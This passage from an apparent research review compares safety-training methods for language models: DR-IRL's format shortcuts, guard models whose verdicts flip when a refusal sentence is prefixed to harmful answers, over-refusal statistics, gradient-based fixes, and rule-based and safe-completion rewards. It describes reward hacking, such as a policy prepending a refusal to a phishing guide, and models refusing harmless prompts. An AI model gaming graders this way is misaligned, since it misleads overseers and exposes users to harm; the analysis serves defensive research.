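Their remedy is the last choice. They tested it with GPT-2 on harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on helpfulness, using each reward model to pick the best of several answers. The remedy had the highest win rates of the three and was about as good as a reward model trained on human preferences. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the remedy's picks beat the preference model's by 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost by 32% to 38% on helpfulness, with the rest ties. But choosing among a few answers optimises less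 strongly against a reward than training does, so these results don't show that the remedy would still work under GRPO.

In DR-IRL, the language model being aligned also wrote the demonstrations, so the demonstrations and the model's replies have the same author. But the short drafts of reasoning still give the demonstrations a distinctive format. The samples printed by Cheng and colleagues contain several clipped phrases, such as "Ethical and legal consequences involved", followed by a dash and a one-line refusal. A plain harmful instruction would not prompt the original model to write this way, so a reward model could tell most demonstrations from most replies by format alone.

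If the reward model had learned to reward clipped phrases and a dash near the end, a phishing guide in that style would outscore a clear refusal in ordinary prose. In GRPO, the policy would first learn the style. Once every answer in a group had it, the style would no longer affect the advantages, and training would depend on whatever else the reward model had learned. If it had learned little else, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would magnify noise.

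A reward model that relied only on a perfectly consistent layout should have scored close to 100% on the ranking test, and DR-IRL's averaged 91%. This is some evidence against total reliance on format, but it doesn't rule out partial reliance.

Sun and van der Schaar's remedy probably wouldn't help here. A model fine-tuned on the terse demonstrations would reproduce their layout, so the positive examples would still look different from the negative ones. A better control would give both sets of examples the same format, either by having the original model answer each request through the same template or by removing the reasoning drafts before scoring.

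### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A related shortcut is to treat the wording of a refusal as proof that an answer is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this shortcut in guard models, also called moderation models. They first examined the training data and found that all 10,651 refusals among WildGuardMix's 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, which is used to train another family of guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

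Training on such data does little to make a guard use the text after a refusal. To test this, the researchers added one sentence, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to the beginning of harmful answers. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they tried three sentences that weren't refusals, including one about the capital of France.

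| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | AEGIS2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Derived from AEGIS2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages are of all the harmful answers in the test, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard had caught 67% of the harmful answers, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. More complete refusals had a larger effect, with "I cannot" alone flipping 4.6% of verdicts and the full sentence flipping 21.4%. On a second test, adding the sentence at the end of the answer flipped 59% of WildGuard's verdicts.

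Feng and colleagues think the guards trained on AEGIS2.0 resist the shortcut because that dataset includes many kinds of safe answers, including explanations of the danger and offers of other help. The guards also differ in their underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The researchers cut the average flip rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining, by switching off a small share of each network's components. Ordinary accuracy changed little.

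DR-IRL's data have a stronger version of the same imbalance. Nearly every demonstration is a refusal, and the demonstration is always the better answer in its comparison. Unless the original model happens to write an answer that refuses and then helps anyway, the data contain none, and the reward model isn't trained to penalise such answers. The policy could then raise its reward by putting a refusal in front of the phishing guide.

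DR-IRL's hardness coefficient wouldn't catch this, because it gives such an answer a low weight, and neither would three of the four safety tests, because they count a partial refusal as a refusal. StrongReject, the fourth, would catch it, because its grader also rates how much help the answer gives. DR-IRL's StrongReject score of 0.936 on Llama suggests that the behaviour isn't common there.

The parallel with guard models isn't exact, because Llama refuses many harmful requests without further training. Some of the answers that DR-IRL's reward models learn to score low are therefore also refusals, in Llama's usual wording. This could make the reward models associate high scores less with refusal in general and more with the particular wording of the demonstrations. Feng and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the size of the effect in a reward model is unknown. Developers could measure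 it by scoring the same harmful answer with and without a refusal sentence.

### Over-refusal

DR-IRL's demonstrations include no harmless requests with helpful answers. The reward model for crime is trained to score refusals higher for questions about stolen card details, but it has no training examples where a helpful answer should score higher, as it should for a question about how to report a stolen card. Its score for that question is therefore an extrapolation, and the simplest pattern in its data favours refusing.

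DR-IRL also trains the policy only on harmful instructions, so training neither rewards nor penalizes refusals of ordinary questions. Any over-refusal would come from the policy applying what it has learned too widely. Some of the data directly encourage this, such as the demonstration of refusing to discuss whether men face unfair treatment. DR-IRL's results don't measure the extent of over-refusal, because the XSTest score counts only refusals of harmful prompts.

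Models from different developers show no trade-off between over-refusal and safety. In 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 ($p = 0.89$) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Their figures for five of the models come from OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives harmful answers to harmful prompts |
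|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to more than one in ten harmful prompts. Qwen did well on both measures. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with a high refusal rate is safe, or that a safe model must refuse too many harmless prompts.

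With only 21 models, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship could exist. The correlation also compares finished models from different developers, so more training on refusals could still both reduce harmful answers and increase over-refusal within a single model.

Refusal patterns also tend to persist within a model family. On ToxiGen, a test about hateful language, Llama-2-7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6%, while the rates for Qwen models stayed low. Cheng and colleagues' Llama model was therefore already prone to over-refusal before they trained it on thousands more refusals.

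The obvious correction, adding harmless prompts with helpful answers, may not be enough. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models still refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about blowing up a balloon, even when the training data label them correctly. They examined gradients, which give the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters.

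In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts all push in similar directions, so their effects add up. For a look-alike prompt $x$, let $m$ be the log probability of refusing minus the log probability of helping. One training step on harmful prompts, with learning rate $\eta$, changes it by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harm}}\big\rangle$$

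Here $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient from the harmful prompts, while $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse $x$ or to answer it. The researchers found that $g_{\text{harm}}$ resembles $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{help}}$. Suppose its inner products with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are 0.5 and 0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Each step then raises $m$ by 0.03, and if nothing offsets this, 100 steps multiply the odds of refusing the balloon question by about 20.

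Their method, GOAL, trains on harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and look-alikes together. It finds the few directions shared by the gradients from harmful prompts and removes them from the look-alikes' gradients, so that learning to answer the balloon question doesn't also push the model towards refusing. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart. Chen and colleagues report relative gains of up to 14% in avoiding over-refusal and 1.2% in safety over the next best method.

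Those results come from supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO's gradients differ because they also make low-scoring answers less likely. But if the same pull exists in GRPO, DR-IRL is poorly equipped to counter it because its data contain no look-alikes.

### Rewards from written rules

Developers can avoid some of these shortcuts by having a grader apply a written policy, instead of inferring the reward from examples. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which break a policy into clauses and give feedback on each. One clause might cover whether the answer contains usable instructions, and another whether it offers the user an alternative.

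A grader that checks for usable instructions was not trained to recognise demonstrations, so there is no reason to expect it to favour five-word drafts. It can also penalise an answer that refuses and then complies.

The rules still have to be right, and the grader has to apply them correctly to cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A policy can exploit the grader's mistakes, and the grader may itself have learned shortcuts. Meta's LlamaGuard3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are general-purpose guards whose makers haven't disclosed the training data. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers flipped 6% to 18% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

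A written policy can also cause over-refusal if it uses the wrong criterion. OpenAI's earlier rules on illicit behaviour required models to refuse whenever a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues show that this made the responses of its o3 model depend on phrasing. o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when a user framed the request as an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked how to "light" the charge from a distance, although both requests were for the same information.

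### Scoring harm and usefulness together

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Each safety category has a written specification of what an answer may contain. In the first stage, a model reads the prompt and the specification, reasons, and then answers. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. A judge model removes unsafe answers. The policy then learns to reproduce the reasoning and answer from the prompt alone.

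Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the specification and 0 for a severe violation, with values between for minor ones. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, can be high in two ways. The answer can do what the user asked, or it can serve the user's wider interests with a reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. With invented scores, the card request might give:

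| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in one line | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Refuses and explains how to protect a card | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Describes common scams, with one usable detail | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Refuses in one line, then gives working instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

This reward favours a refusal only if it is useful. A harmful answer that includes refusal wording is still scored as harmful, provided the grader reads all of it. But the reward can score a mild violation above a bare refusal, as in the third row. STAIR's formula, by contrast, scores every safe answer above every unsafe one.

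Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear. On openly malicious prompts it was about as safe, and its safe answers scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, as expected if the reward tolerates mild violations. The researchers think most of these extra failures are minor.

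They also graded how serious the failures were, on a scale combining the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. The safe-completion version's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the other version's. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other, and gave it the lowest safety rating a third less often. They also found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

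The largest difference in severity is on prompts about dangerous biology. Among the unsafe answers from o3, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is weaker evidence about the training method, because the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. In the controlled pair, safe completions left the rate of unsafe answers on biology prompts about the same and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

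The severity score helps with rare hazards only if the policy produces a dangerous answer during training and the grader recognises the danger. A grader that has little information about an unusual method of self-harm could give instructions for it full marks for both safety and helpfulness, and the policy would then learn to provide them.
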